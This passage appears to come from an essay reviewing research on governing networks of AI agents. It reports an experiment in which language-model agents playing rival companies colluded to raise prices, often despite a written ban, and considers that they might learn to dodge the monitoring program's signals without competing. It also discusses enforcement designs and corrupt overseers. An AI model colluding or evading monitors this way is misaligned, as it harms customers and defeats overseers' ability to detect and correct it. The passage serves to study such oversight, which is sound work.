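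The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the companies had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion, such as a company making almost only one good. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension. A company that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced its fines.

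With the profits calculated above, the lowest fine would cost a colluding company 630, which would deter it only if the chance of a fine in each round were at least 56%. The second fine would cost 1,350, which would deter it even if the chance were 26%. Escalating fines can therefore deter a company even when the program misses many violations.

The study used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition.

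| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. This supports Bariach and Law's view that good norms do little for a network if nobody enforces them. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so although mixing models can make agents' errors less alike, it did not protect the market.

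The companies did not simply learn to obey, as the program took action in all but nine of the 90 runs. It issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions.

A more serious problem is that the program punished much the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion. The companies might have learned to avoid those signs without competing harder. For example, if each made 30 units of both goods, the price would stay at 70 and each would earn 1,500 a round, more than they would earn by competing. The researchers would have measured no collusion, although the program also checked for suspiciously similar output and might have caught them. Total profits fell by 16% under the penalties, but fines account for some of that fall, so prices would be better evidence of whether the companies competed harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that companies might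 learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

Every market in the study had only two companies, and a single program enforced the rules. The companies could not vote on the rules or replace the program. The study is therefore good evidence that penalties can change how agents behave, but it doesn't show that a network can enforce rules without a centre.

A smaller experiment comes closer to a network that governs itself. Ruan and Zhang report that Dante (2025) repeated one of Ostrom's experiments with five language-model agents. The agents got the full benefit of their shared resource when they could make agreements and punish those who broke them, but failed when they could only talk. They may depend on enforcement more than people do, but five agents with a single owner are weak evidence about thousands of agents with many owners.

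### Proposals that still need a trial

Tomašev and colleagues describe many of their measures as not yet fully developed in practice. They report no trials among AI agents of the directory of owners, the separated sub-markets, the capability caps, the search for intelligence cores or the tax on power. Circuit breakers have been used on stock exchanges, but the traders there can't copy themselves or split into new firms within seconds.

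The separation of powers is also largely a design. Ruan, whose employer would supply the blockchain, illustrates it with an imagined system for payments between countries. Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment in which 200 agents will share a pool of resources for 200 rounds under four sets of rules, ranging from none to the complete constitution. At the start, 15% of the agents will be hostile. Halfway through, the researchers will add 15 more hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable ones and declare a finished piece of work faulty. They also plan runs with up to 1,000 agents. When they published the plan, they had not chosen the main model for the agents.

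Their plan leaves out corrupt owners and treats the administrative agents as trustworthy, so it will not test what happens when somebody takes control of the enforcer. Researchers could study this by repeating the market experiment with five overseers instead of one program, and secretly instructing one overseer to favour one of the companies. If the penalties still reduced collusion, and the corrupt overseer could not use them to drive the other company out of the market, the experiment would provide direct evidence that a network can split enforcement among several overseers and still enforce its rules.
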